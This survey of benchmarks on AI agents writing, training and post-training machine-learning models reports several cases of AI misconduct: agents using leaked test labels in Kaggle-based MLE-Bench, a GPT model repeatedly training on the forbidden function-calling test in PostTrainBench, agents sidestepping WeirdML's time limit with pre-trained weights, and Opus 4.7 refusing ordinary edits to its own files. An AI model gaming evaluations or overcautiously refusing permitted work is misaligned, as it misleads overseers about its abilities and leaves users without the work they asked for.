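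Practitioners often recommend checking code by overfitting one batch, but this check is weak on its own. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, inserted 17 types of silent fault into working networks, such as a layer that the program never calls or an optimiser that lacks the last layer's weights. On 191 networks of kinds not used to develop his tool, overfitting one batch caught 22% of the faults. Most of these faults don't stop the loss from falling, so the code passes. His version of the check required the loss to fall by only 10%. The broadcasting fault could pass that version, but not one that requires a loss near zero.

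A smoke test, which ran one training step and checked that the loss was finite, caught almost none of the faults. This is a little worrying because the agents in DeployBench often trusted quick checks of their own. The full set of 18 checks in *torchtest2* caught 78%, but Gwardys chose the faults and designed checks for them, so that figure is flattering. Of 28 PyTorch bugs that people posted on Stack Overflow, only 3 were of a kind the tool could test for. The others included crashes and faults in the data pipeline or the metrics. None of the 18 checks tests for a missing causal mask.

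The tool did find a silent fault in timm, a widely used library of image networks. Its GCViT network mixed up information from different images in a batch, so its prediction for one image depended on which others were processed with it. This happened because a command repeated items in the order 0, 1, 0, 1, while the rest of the code required 0, 0, 1, 1. The fault did not show in the loss or accuracy curves.

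### Faults in single functions, 2025

Deep-Bench was an early benchmark of how models handle deep-learning code in particular. It has 520 functions from 30 public projects, and each function has at least three tests. In February 2025, GPT-4o solved 31% at the first attempt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 28%. GPT-4o had solved 60% on DS-1000, an older benchmark whose snippets are only a few lines long.

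GPT-4o's success rate varied only modestly by stage of the program. It solved 33% of the functions for preparing data or formatting outputs, 31% of those for training and 26% of those that build the network. The rate varied more by type of task. It was 58% for recommendation systems and 19% for image segmentation, which labels every pixel of a picture. Some of these groups are small, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

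To classify the failures, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues extended a list of ten fault types from a study of general code. That study, *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024), examined 333 faulty programs from three older models. The table compares the shares of the main fault types, with the second column calculated from the published counts.

| Type of fault | General code, older models | Deep-learning code, GPT-4o |
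|---|---|---|
| Misreads the request | 20.8% | 28.5% |
| Arithmetic or logic error | Not a category | 17.1% |
| Wrong type of input to a function | 5.9% | 15.2% |
| Wrong attribute or library call | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Forgets an unusual case | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Uses something that doesn't exist | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Syntax error | 6.1% | 0% |

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues conclude that deep-learning code leads to more misreadings and calculation errors. That is plausible, since the code involves more mathematics, but the comparison changes the model as well as the type of code. GPT-4o was much stronger than the models Tambon and colleagues studied, which probably explains the absence of syntax errors. About 43% of the faults in Deep-Bench were not specific to deep learning.

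Some of the mistakes were ones that people also make. In code for rotating and stretching an image, GPT-4o applied the horizontal scale to the cosine terms but not to the sine terms. It also called `torch.idct`, a function that PyTorch doesn't have. Tensor shape errors were more common in the generated code than in the human-written code examined in an earlier study, while misused library functions were common in both.

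GPT-4o had to write each function without running it. An agent that runs its code would immediately detect the missing function and many of the shape errors, but it might not detect the missing scale, because the program would still return an image.

### Changes to real projects, 2026

*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the work that surrounds a model in use, such as checking incoming data, recording how a network was trained, serving its predictions and monitoring them. The benchmark has 212 tasks in 31 public projects, and the evaluation used 187 of them. Each task describes a change to make, and hidden tests check whether the new behaviour works and whether the old behaviour still does.

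The tasks target faults that are easy to overlook. For each task, a language model wrote a correct solution and a plausible but faulty one, and the tests had to distinguish between them. A faulty版 solution might calculate a feature differently in training and in use, so that the network receives inputs it never learned to handle. Another might add a safety check that can never fail.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tests passed |
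|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Simple scaffold with GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |

Tran and colleagues take the gap between the two columns as a sign of partial progress, but the scores in the second column may be misleadingly high. About 57% of the tests check behaviour the project already had before the agent changed anything. If the pass rate covers tests of both old and new behaviour, as its definition suggests, an agent that did nothing would score about 57%. Both versions of Claude Code scored lower, perhaps because one broken import can cause every test that loads the file to fail.

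GPT-5.5 completed nearly twice as many tasks in Codex as in the simple scaffold, so the tools around a model seem to matter here. It is hard to say which tools, because the paper describes the simple scaffold in one place as able to run code and in another as lacking test execution and repair.

The coding agents did best on monitoring and end-to-end tasks, while several struggled with feature engineering (turning raw data into inputs for the network) and serving predictions. The end-to-end result is surprising because those tasks span several stages. Agents did well on them possibly because the task descriptions are very detailed. For example, one about hospital waiting times specifies the minimum number of rows, the permitted share of duplicates and the maximum response time.

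The failed tasks break down as follows:

| Fault | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete behaviour | 56.8% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Failed or missing import | 20.5% | 20.0% | 34.7% |
| Missing software package | 13.6% | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| Missing file | 4.5% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Syntax error | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unreadable settings or data | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
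| Tests ran out of time | 0.0% | 14.0% | 1.3% |

These percentages are shares of each agent's failures, so Codex's 56.8% doesn't mean it wrote more incomplete code than the others. Codex failed less often overall, and import errors made up a smaller share of its failures than of Sonnet's. Some import errors may also occur because a hidden test looks for a function in a particular file.

### What has become rare and what persists

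Syntax errors are now rare. They made up 6% of the faults in the study of older models, none of those in GPT-4o's deep-learning code, and at most 3.4% of the coding agents' failures in 2026. Calls to functions that don't exist should also matter less now that agents run their code, but MLOps-Bench doesn't count them separately.

Models can also repair some well-known silent faults. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote benchmarks for other agents. A language model reviewing one draft flagged two tasks as too familiar. In one, the program never cleared its gradients, and in the other, it discarded its only batch because the batch was incomplete. Muse Spark had solved both perfectly, and a smaller model had scored at least 87.5%.

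Less familiar faults are harder. In one of the benchmarks, SilentTrain Bench, agents repair code that runs but performs worse than it should, with faults documented in public projects such as PyTorch and nanoGPT. Muse Spark, which also wrote the benchmark, scored above 92 out of 100 on the early versions. The researchers then told it to use complete source files instead of excerpts, set jobs that take several hours, and test how the repaired code behaves. On the hardest accepted version, Muse Spark scored 64.2 and two smaller models scored 54.2 and 48.8. Without this advice, the best version Muse Spark wrote was much easier, with scores from 83.8 to 88.1.

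There were only ten tasks and one attempt at each, and Li and colleagues selected the version on which Muse Spark did worst, so chance probably lowered its score somewhat. But the agents knew that the code contained a fault. An agent that has written its own training script gets no such warning, and noticing a fault may be harder than repairing it.

In all three studies of generated code, models commonly misread requirements or met them only in part, from the older models that Tambon and colleagues examined to GPT-5.5. GPT-4o in 2025 and Codex in 2026 both scored 31%, but GPT-4o was writing single functions and Codex was changing whole projects, which is a much larger task, so the equal scores don't mean that progress has stopped. Missing packages and broken imports also persist, even though an agent could find most of them by running the finished code in a clean environment.

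Neither Deep-Bench nor MLOps-Bench shows how often current agents forget a causal mask or leak test data. Such leaks are especially likely to survive an agent's own checks because they raise the score. An agent that keeps the best-scoring version will tend to keep the leak, whether it was accidental or deliberate.

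## Can an agent design and train a good model on its own?

Agents can usually design and train a good model on their own when the task is small and has a fixed measure of success. The best agents now earn medals in most of the past Kaggle contests in a standard benchmark, although leaked answers have probably inflated some scores. They succeed mainly by combining known methods and trying many variants. There is much less evidence that they can invent better kinds of network.

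### Seven tasks on one graphics processor

In 1GC-7RC, the agent gets a weak training script and has to produce a better model before its time runs out. Kampa and colleagues wanted to know whether agents can build networks from scratch, so they allowed no internet access, no extra software and, except in image segmentation, no pretrained weights. (PostTrainBench, by contrast, has agents improve existing language models.)

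An agent's aggregate score in 1GC-7RC is its average gain over the baseline starting code across the seven tasks. On the Shakespeare task, Opus 4.7 lowered the score from 3.438 to 2.086 bits per character, a gain of (3.438 − 2.086) / 3.438, or 0.393. Its average gain over all seven tasks was 0.302, or about 30%.

| Model | Aggregate score | Training scripts per task | Valid runs out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
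| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.302 | 8 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.293 | 11 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.287 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.281 | 11 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.233 | 13 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.190 | 12 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | +0.188 | 13 | 33 |

The order of the top four could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5's accuracy in image classification typically varied by 0.05 between runs, which is enough to change a single run's aggregate score by 0.02. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is only 0.015.

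The gap between Opus 4.7 and Qwen is much larger, but about four-fifths of it comes from the two image tasks. In segmentation, Qwen and Kimi K2.5 averaged worse than the starting code. In forecasting, three agents, including Opus 4.6, averaged only slightly worse than the starting code.

The scores may also be a little too high, because on four of the seven tasks the final score comes from the validation set, which the agents could use to choose between their models.

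### What the better agents did differently

On the Shakespeare task, the Kimi and Qwen agents used components common in recent language models, such as rotary position embeddings, a newer way of encoding each character's position. The Claude agents and GPT-5.5 kept the older design of nanoGPT, a popular small implementation, and tuned it more carefully. Kampa and colleagues conclude that the weaker agents chose modern designs even when these didn't suit the time limit. For instance, Qwen's 24-layer network only matched an 8-layer network by Kimi K2.6.

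This explanation is plausible but not well supported. Kimi K2.6 averaged 2.174 on Shakespeare, slightly better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the modern design did not obviously hurt its score. Like Qwen, both Kimi agents fell behind mostly on the image tasks.

GPT-5.5 was the only agent that combined different kinds of model. Such a combination, called an ensemble, often beats its best member because its members' different mistakes partly cancel out. To classify news articles, GPT-5.5 combined a neural network that reads individual characters with a much older method based on word counts. It averaged 93.2%, compared with 92.1% for the next best agent. GPT-5.5 had the best single run on four of the seven tasks, each time with an ensemble.

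Sonnet 4.6 got a similar benefit from one network by averaging its segmentation predictions for each picture and two mirror images of it. Its average score was 0.832, and the next best was 0.807. Kimi K2.6 had the best forecasting run with a very simple model. It trained the model on both the training and validation data, minimizing absolute error instead of squared error.

According to Kampa and colleagues, details like these decided five of the seven tasks, and only one agent found the winning detail in each. They see this as a lack of creativity in the other agents. But these tricks are all well known, so the winning agents showed good judgement about when to use them, not an ability to invent new ones.

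Agents that launched more training scripts tended to have lower aggregate scores. In one run on the molecule task, Qwen launched 36 scripts, all training the same type of network with different settings. Opus 4.7 typically tried three to seven types of network and then refined the best. With a fixed time limit, more scripts also leave less time for each, and an agent whose scripts keep crashing will launch more of them. We can't tell from a correlation across only seven agents which of these explanations matters most.

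GPT-5.5 also stopped early, using half of its time on average. Kampa and colleagues suspect it was saving tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost. In segmentation, it used 27 of its 80 minutes and finished behind all three Claude agents, so more training might have helped there.

### Good models that the evaluator could not load

Six of the 245 runs produced no valid score, and three of those failed because of how the agent saved its work. Two runs by Sonnet 4.6 and one by Opus 4.6 used `torch.compile`, a PyTorch command that makes a network run faster:

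```python
model = torch.compile(model)
torch.save(model.state_dict(), path)
```

The first line wraps the network in another object, and PyTorch then adds `_orig_mod.` to the start of every weight's name in the saved file. The evaluator builds the original network and rejects the file when the weight names don't match. Saving the weights from the original network instead of the wrapper avoids the problem. Several other agents used `torch.compile` without making this mistake. Loading one early checkpoint with the supplied evaluator would have revealed it.

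The other three failures had different causes. Opus 4.7 once refused to edit its own files because it thought they were third-party code that might be malicious. Qwen failed once because `torch.compile` crashed and Qwen couldn't remove the line that called it. In its other failed run, Qwen changed the colours of the segmentation labels as well as the pictures, which also caused a crash. It found the error and wrote three corrected scripts, but none finished in time.

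### Medals in past Kaggle contests

*MLE-Bench*, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent gets the description and the data, normally has 24 hours, and submits a file of predictions. Kaggle doesn't publish the test answers, so the benchmark splits the public training data into new training and test sets. The rank needed for each medal depends on how many human teams entered:

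| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, for example, bronze requires finishing in the top 200 and gold in the top 14. The comparison is approximate because the human scores come from the original test set. The agents' training data may also include discussions of the winning solutions, since the contests are old and public.

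At release, the best agent used OpenAI's o1-preview with a scaffold called AIDE and earned medals in 16.9% of the contests. In February 2026, an entry called Disarray reached 77.8% by combining four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. More recently, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% with a 48-hour limit. That result comes from one run per contest, while entries on the public leaderboard are supposed to average at least three.

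Disarray has a tick in the leaderboard's "known leakage" column. According to the footnote, some contests are partly exploitable, and a tick means the entrants reported that their own agent used leaked test labels. In one such contest, agents predict which requests for free pizza on an online forum succeeded. The data include the giver's name, if known, so a name in that field shows that the request succeeded.

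The two best entries without a tick, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both scored 61.3%, so the rise from 16.9% to 77.8% overstates the progress that we can attribute to better modelling, though it's hard to say by how much. The maintainers list four contests whose files give away test answers. These make up only 5.3% of the total, so Disarray would still score about 72% without any medals from them. Its lead may therefore be mostly real, unless it exploited leaks that aren't on the list. Entries without a tick may also have benefited from leaks, because an agent can use a leaked column without its developers noticing.

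Medal rates are also noisy. *MLE-World* (2026) tested agents on 17 contests, and one contest accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals, while nine produced no medals. AIDE won gold twice as often as a rival scaffold, but the rival's average rank among the human entrants was 10 percentile points higher. In three MLE-bench contests, the top and median human scores are almost the same, so a tiny improvement can earn a medal.

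Papers also count successes differently, which makes their results harder to compare. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 contests, or 72%, but it counts a contest if any of three runs earned a medal, and notes that this is not an average score. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with the leaderboard because the conditions differ.

### What a search scaffold does

Most high-scoring entries use a scaffold that manages a search through many versions of a program. The procedure is roughly as follows:

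1. The model drafts several complete training scripts with different approaches.
2. The scaffold runs each script and scores it on data held back from training.
3. The scaffold picks a script to work on. The model repairs it if it crashed, or tries to improve it if it ran.
4. The scaffold keeps the old version, so that it can return later and try a different change. The versions form a tree with many branches.
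5. In some scaffolds, the model also merges good ideas from two branches into one script.
6. When time runs out, the scaffold submits the version with the best score.

*MLEvolve* (2026), for example, starts with three drafts, works on three branches at a time, and stops after 500 steps or 12 hours.

Models and scaffolds have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of entries that share a model or a scaffold. The table shows the proportion of all 75 contests in which each entry won a medal.

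| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, with GPT-4o | MLAB: 1.6% | AIDE: 8.6% |
| Scaffold, with o1-preview | AIDE: 17.1% | R&D-Agent: 22.4% |
| Scaffold, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent: 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0: 59.6% |
| Model, with AIDE | GPT-4o: 8.6% | o1-preview: 17.1% |
| Model, with R&D-Agent | o1-preview: 22.4% | GPT-5: 35.1% |
| Model, with Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 59.6% | Gemini 3 Pro: 64.4% |
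| Time, with PiEvolve | 12 hours: 52.0% | 24 hours: 61.3% |

Changing the scaffold raised the score by 5 to 16 points, and changing the model raised it by 5 to 13. These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled. For example, GPT-5 had 12 hours and o1-preview had 24, so the table probably understates the benefit of switching from o1-preview to GPT-5. Still, a large part of the rise since 2024 seems to come from scaffolds and longer searches, so giving the same model a simple prompt probably won't produce the same results.

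The rule for choosing which script to revise may matter less than other parts of the scaffold. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared four simple rules on 29 contests: writing independent scripts and keeping the best, always revising the latest script, always revising the best script so far, and revising the best script but also giving turns to rarely tried ones. None of the differences between these rules was clearly larger than chance. Malena, a more complete agent, had a medal rate 7 to 12 percentage points higher than the three rules for which the paper reports a comparison, but its average rank was clearly better than that of only one of them.

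The tools and instructions around the model seem to make more difference. In *MLExpert* (2026), the small model Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 47.0% of MLE-bench's 22 easiest contests with a scaffold built for machine learning, and in 36.4% with Claude Code, a general coding tool. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports that its system's medal rate on the same contests rose from 40.9% to 77.3% after the system built a library of reusable skills. But the higher figure apparently covers several rounds of work and the lower one a single pass, so some of the rise may come from the extra attempts.

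Success on MLE-bench doesn't necessarily carry over to specialised contests. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE and two other scaffolds, running GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models, on medical imaging contests. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts, because the agents lacked knowledge of the field and had trouble with the engineering.

### Beating published results

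*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. For each task, the agents received a problem, a dataset and a measure of success, but no starting code. They had 24 hours on an H200 GPU to beat the best published result the researchers could find, without being told that result or the method behind it.

Each of the 14 agents combined a model with a scaffold and had at least ten runs per task. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, were fairly old or small by the standards of February 2026. Only a little over half of the runs produced a valid submission. Agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks, counting the best run on each.

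To average results across tasks, Lupidi and colleagues first transform each score s into

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible score|

They then rescale φ so that the worst run gets 0 and the published result gets 1. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in error raises the score equally, so improving accuracy from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. The average score over all runs was 0.24, with invalid runs counted as zero.

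The most detailed example of an agent beating a published result is a task in which the program must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The published result, 90.5%, came from a single pretrained language network, RoBERTa, with further training on the task. An agent using gpt-oss-120b scored 93.1% by training a larger version of RoBERTa and another network, DeBERTa, then training a third, simple model to combine their predictions.

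This is a real improvement, but the four published results that agents beat were modest targets. In one case, the agent used DeBERTa to beat a result from 2020. In another, it trained a network on ride-sharing records and beat a general forecasting network that had never trained on those data. Lupidi and colleagues also count a task as a win if any run succeeded, and 14 agents with ten runs each made at least 140 attempts per task. Only 1.58% of results beat the published score. Newer models would probably do better, so the 16 failures are not a good guide to what agents can do now.

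### Unfamiliar datasets

Remembering the usual solution helps an agent on tasks from papers and contests. WeirdML uses unusual datasets instead. In one task, the network receives 512 points on a plane, some of which outline a shape while the rest are noise, and must classify the shape as a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star. The points are in no meaningful order, and in the hard version the shape can have any position, size and rotation. A standard image classifier can't take such data directly, so the language model has to design a suitable network or find a way to convert the points.

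Version 2 has 17 tasks, and the author has published details of only six to keep the others out of training data. In the standard test, the model can't run code itself. It submits a program, which has 120 seconds to train and make predictions on an older graphics card. The model then sees the printed output and the test accuracy. It gets five submissions, and the best one counts, so the scores are slightly too high.

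In 2026, the author also tested two coding agents, which could explore the data and train networks before submitting anything. WeirdML reports these averages:

| Model | Without an agent | As an agent | Cost per task, without and with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% | $2.6 and $5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% | $1.8 and $9.0 |

The best scores that any model had achieved on each task average 92.3%, so both agents were close to the known limit. They rarely set new records on individual tasks but came near the best known score much more consistently. Each model had only two agent runs, so the small difference between the agents means little.

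Some of the submissions also avoided the 120-second training limit. On five tasks, Opus 4.7 trained a network beforehand, converted its weights to text and pasted the text into the program. GPT-5.5 did the same on four tasks. The rules allowed this, and the author kept the results because only one of these submissions beat the previous record for its task. But their scores measure how well an agent can train a network with more time, not how well it can do so in two minutes.

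### Claims of new architectures

An agent can do well in all these tests by choosing from existing designs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, claim that their system, ASI-Arch, can design new ones. One part of the system proposes a new network and writes its code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyses the results for the next round. They reported that 1,773 experiments produced 105 new architectures that beat the best existing ones.

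The system worked on linear attention. Ordinary attention keeps information about every earlier word, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention compresses this information into a fixed-size store, which takes less memory and computation but loses detail. Researchers have designed many versions, including DeltaNet and Mamba2, which differ in what they store and how they update it.

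The first version of the paper described the system as the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". It drew attention online, partly because readers found its title and abstract boastful. At least one reader also asked whether the methods were sound. The current version has a new title and a more restrained abstract, but it keeps the central claim that the best design improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does.

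*ASI-Evolve* (2026), a follow-up, reports Mamba2's improvement as 0.34 points, so a gain nearly three times as large is about one point. That could be useful if it is real and holds in larger networks, but it is small enough for chance to matter.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that ASI-Arch made more discoveries as it used more computing power. This is weak evidence that the system learns, because more experiments also produce more lucky results. A better test would be for another group to retrain the best designs and DeltaNet with several new seeds and at a larger size.

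*ASI-Evolve* reports a gain nearly three times Mamba2's. Its system started with about 150 notes from 100 papers on efficient networks. It also tests each new design for a faulty causal mask, because a design with that fault could otherwise easily win the search.

### A person directing the agents

In March 2026, Chris Deotte, working with three language models, won a Kaggle contest against human competitors. The task was to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. The contest was part of Kaggle's Playground series, which is mainly for practice. Deotte describes the win in NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026).

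Deotte used GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. He told them to follow a procedure that expert Kaggle competitors had already worked out. The language models explored the data, trained simple models, created new input columns, and then combined the best models. The winning entry stacked 150 models in four levels, with models at the higher levels learning from the predictions of those below.

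Stacking can easily leak answers. If a model predicts the rows it trained on, its predictions look too accurate, and the next level learns to give them too much weight. Deotte therefore had the agents split the training data into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

The win is good evidence that the final predictions were accurate, because Kaggle scored them on hidden data. It is weaker evidence of what the agents contributed, because Deotte chose the procedure and guided the work, and there was no comparison with how he would have done without them. He also wrote the account for NVIDIA, which sells the processors and promotes the software that he credits with speeding up the experiments. He attributes the win to the agents removing the bottleneck of writing code, which let him test far more ideas.

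## Can an agent train a language model?

Agents can make a raw language model more useful, but it usually remains much worse than the version its developer released. In a test from March 2026, the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the two, and a later result on the same test reached 47%. When agents start from a model its developer has already finished, they make it worse about as often as they improve it.

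### What an agent has to build

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they start from random weights and train the network to predict a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. A base model has learned a lot but tends to continue whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. In post-training, developers train the base model to follow instructions and answer in a usable form, which produces an instruction-tuned model.

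To post-train a language model, an agent first needs example questions with good answers. It can download a public collection, have another model write the examples, or write them itself. It then trains the base model to predict each answer from its question, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

Some agents add a stage of reinforcement learning. In one method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Suppose two of eight answers are right and each right answer earns 1 point. The average score is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely. If all eight are wrong, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from that question. Reinforcement learning therefore works badly on a model that almost never succeeds, which is one reason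 to do supervised fine-tuning first.

Finally, the agent has to test its checkpoints and choose one to submit. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-training is therefore more than a coding problem. The agent also has to plan, keep long jobs running, and track its experiments over many hours.

### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In each run, the agent had to raise one model's score on one of seven tests. It had ten hours, one H100 processor and internet access, but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. The rules banned training on the test questions, changing the scoring program and submitting someone else's model. If a language model acting as judge found a violation, the run received the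 base model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (official version's score − base model's score)

With these weights, the overall share of the gap closed is the plain average of the shares on the seven tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in March 2026. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models, with the shares calculated from the published scores.

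| Test | Base model | Base model shown examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
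| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6%, GPT-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.2%. Each score typically varied by 1 to 2.5 points between runs, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The improvement over older models is much clearer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%.

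The scores are probably slightly too high, because agents could use the target test itself to choose between checkpoints.

### How much of the gain is formatting

The third column of the table shows how the base models perform without any training when the prompt includes a few worked examples. On four of the seven tests, these prompts did slightly better than ten hours of work by Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't exact, because they also left out the chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's). But it suggests that much of the training only taught the models to present answers they could already produce.

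On GPQA, for example, random guessing would score 25%, but the base models scored 8.5%, largely because they often failed to answer in the required form. Opus 4.6 closed 61% of the gap, and an agent that taught its model only to pick one of the options would close 60%.

Function calling also depends heavily on form, because the model has to turn a request into a command that another program can execute, with exactly the right names and values. Together, function calling and GPQA account for 60% of Opus 4.6's total gain. On its *PostTrainBench* page, Epoch AI describes the final score as reflecting broad post-training competence, which seems generous given how much of the score comes from two tests.

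Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing formats and teaching models to follow instructions. Going much further probably requires harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on the outputs of a stronger model.

Agents sometimes beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. These scores are impressive because the agents had only ten hours on one processor, while official post-training can take thousands of processor-hours. But the agents had to improve only one skill, while the developers wanted a model that could do many things. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% score, also repeatedly trained on the function-calling test in other runs.

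The third win that Rank and colleagues report is less convincing. An agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for Google's. The test has 448 questions, so the two-point gap is about nine questions and could easily be luck.

### What a run looks like

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then searched the web for a dataset and wrote a training script with a filter for examples that resembled the test. The first attempt used 203,178 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours, 38% of the way through.

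Opus 4.5 cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training, but the scoring program couldn't load the trained model because a configuration file was missing. The agent found the cause and downloaded the file, and the trained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

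This is competent work, except that the agent failed to estimate how long its first attempt would take. Other agents did worse. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without producing a usable model, and its overall score of 7.4% was slightly below that of the untouched base models.

Stronger agents often stopped early too. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours. Opus 4.5 used more of its time but gained little after the fifth hour, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

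The scaffold made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode.

### Agents rarely change their plan

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Most agents wrote several versions of their training script, changing the data or the settings but keeping the same basic method.

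Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, measured this habit in the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. Agents changed their training method, source of data or sequence of stages in only 74 of the 3,557 steps from one training attempt to the next, or 2.1%. The first choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually trained all the model's weights, whereas Codex usually trained a small set of added weights.

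Lim and colleagues could confirm that training had started in only 900 of the runs, or two thirds. In the rest, the agent apparently never updated the model. Their description of the agents as reliable at carrying out a chosen plan therefore seems too favourable, although it may well fit the best agents, since the runs include weak agents as well as strong ones.

They then tried to help Opus 4.6 on three of the tests, using Qwen3-1.7B and four A800 GPUs. Without help, Opus 4.6 closed 48.6% of the gap to the official version. With a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed each checkpoint, it closed 75.1%. The second agent's diagnoses helped most. Opus 4.6 adopted all 22 of that agent's suggestions for improving the current method, but none of its 21 suggestions for switching to a different one. On the programming test, Opus 4.6 wrote a reinforcement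 learning script but never ran it.

A single human instruction did change the agent's plan. Lim and colleagues resumed one run on each test from a saved point in the middle, told the agent to switch to a particular method, and compared the result with what the agent had achieved by itself in the remaining time. Switching raised the final score on all three tests, including by 17.4 points on school maths. When they asked the agent to reconsider its method without naming another, it kept the old one every time.

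The researchers made only one comparison per test, and they chose both when to switch and which new method to use. The results show that a better method was available in those three runs, but not how often switching would help. An agent with a few hours left has good reasons to stick with a method that works. Still, the agents changed their method in at most about one step in ten even on AIME, where their scores were close to zero and they had little to lose.

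### Later scores

In the version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML 2026, the best agent scores 27.9%, while the official models' score is still 51.1%. If the base models' average is unchanged, the agent closes 47% of the gap between the base models and the official ones.

Newer results are harder to compare because the benchmark has changed. *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses version 1.2, which has six tests and leaves out function calling. Omitting that test would lower the share of the gap that Opus 4.6 closed in March from 36% to 27%, with no change in its models. *RSI-Master* (2026) uses all seven tests, weighted equally, but only one base model, Qwen3-4B. An existing system called Kimi Agent Swarm scored 46.5% in that setup, compared with 28.1% for the base model and 66.5% for the official version, so it closed 48% of the gap.

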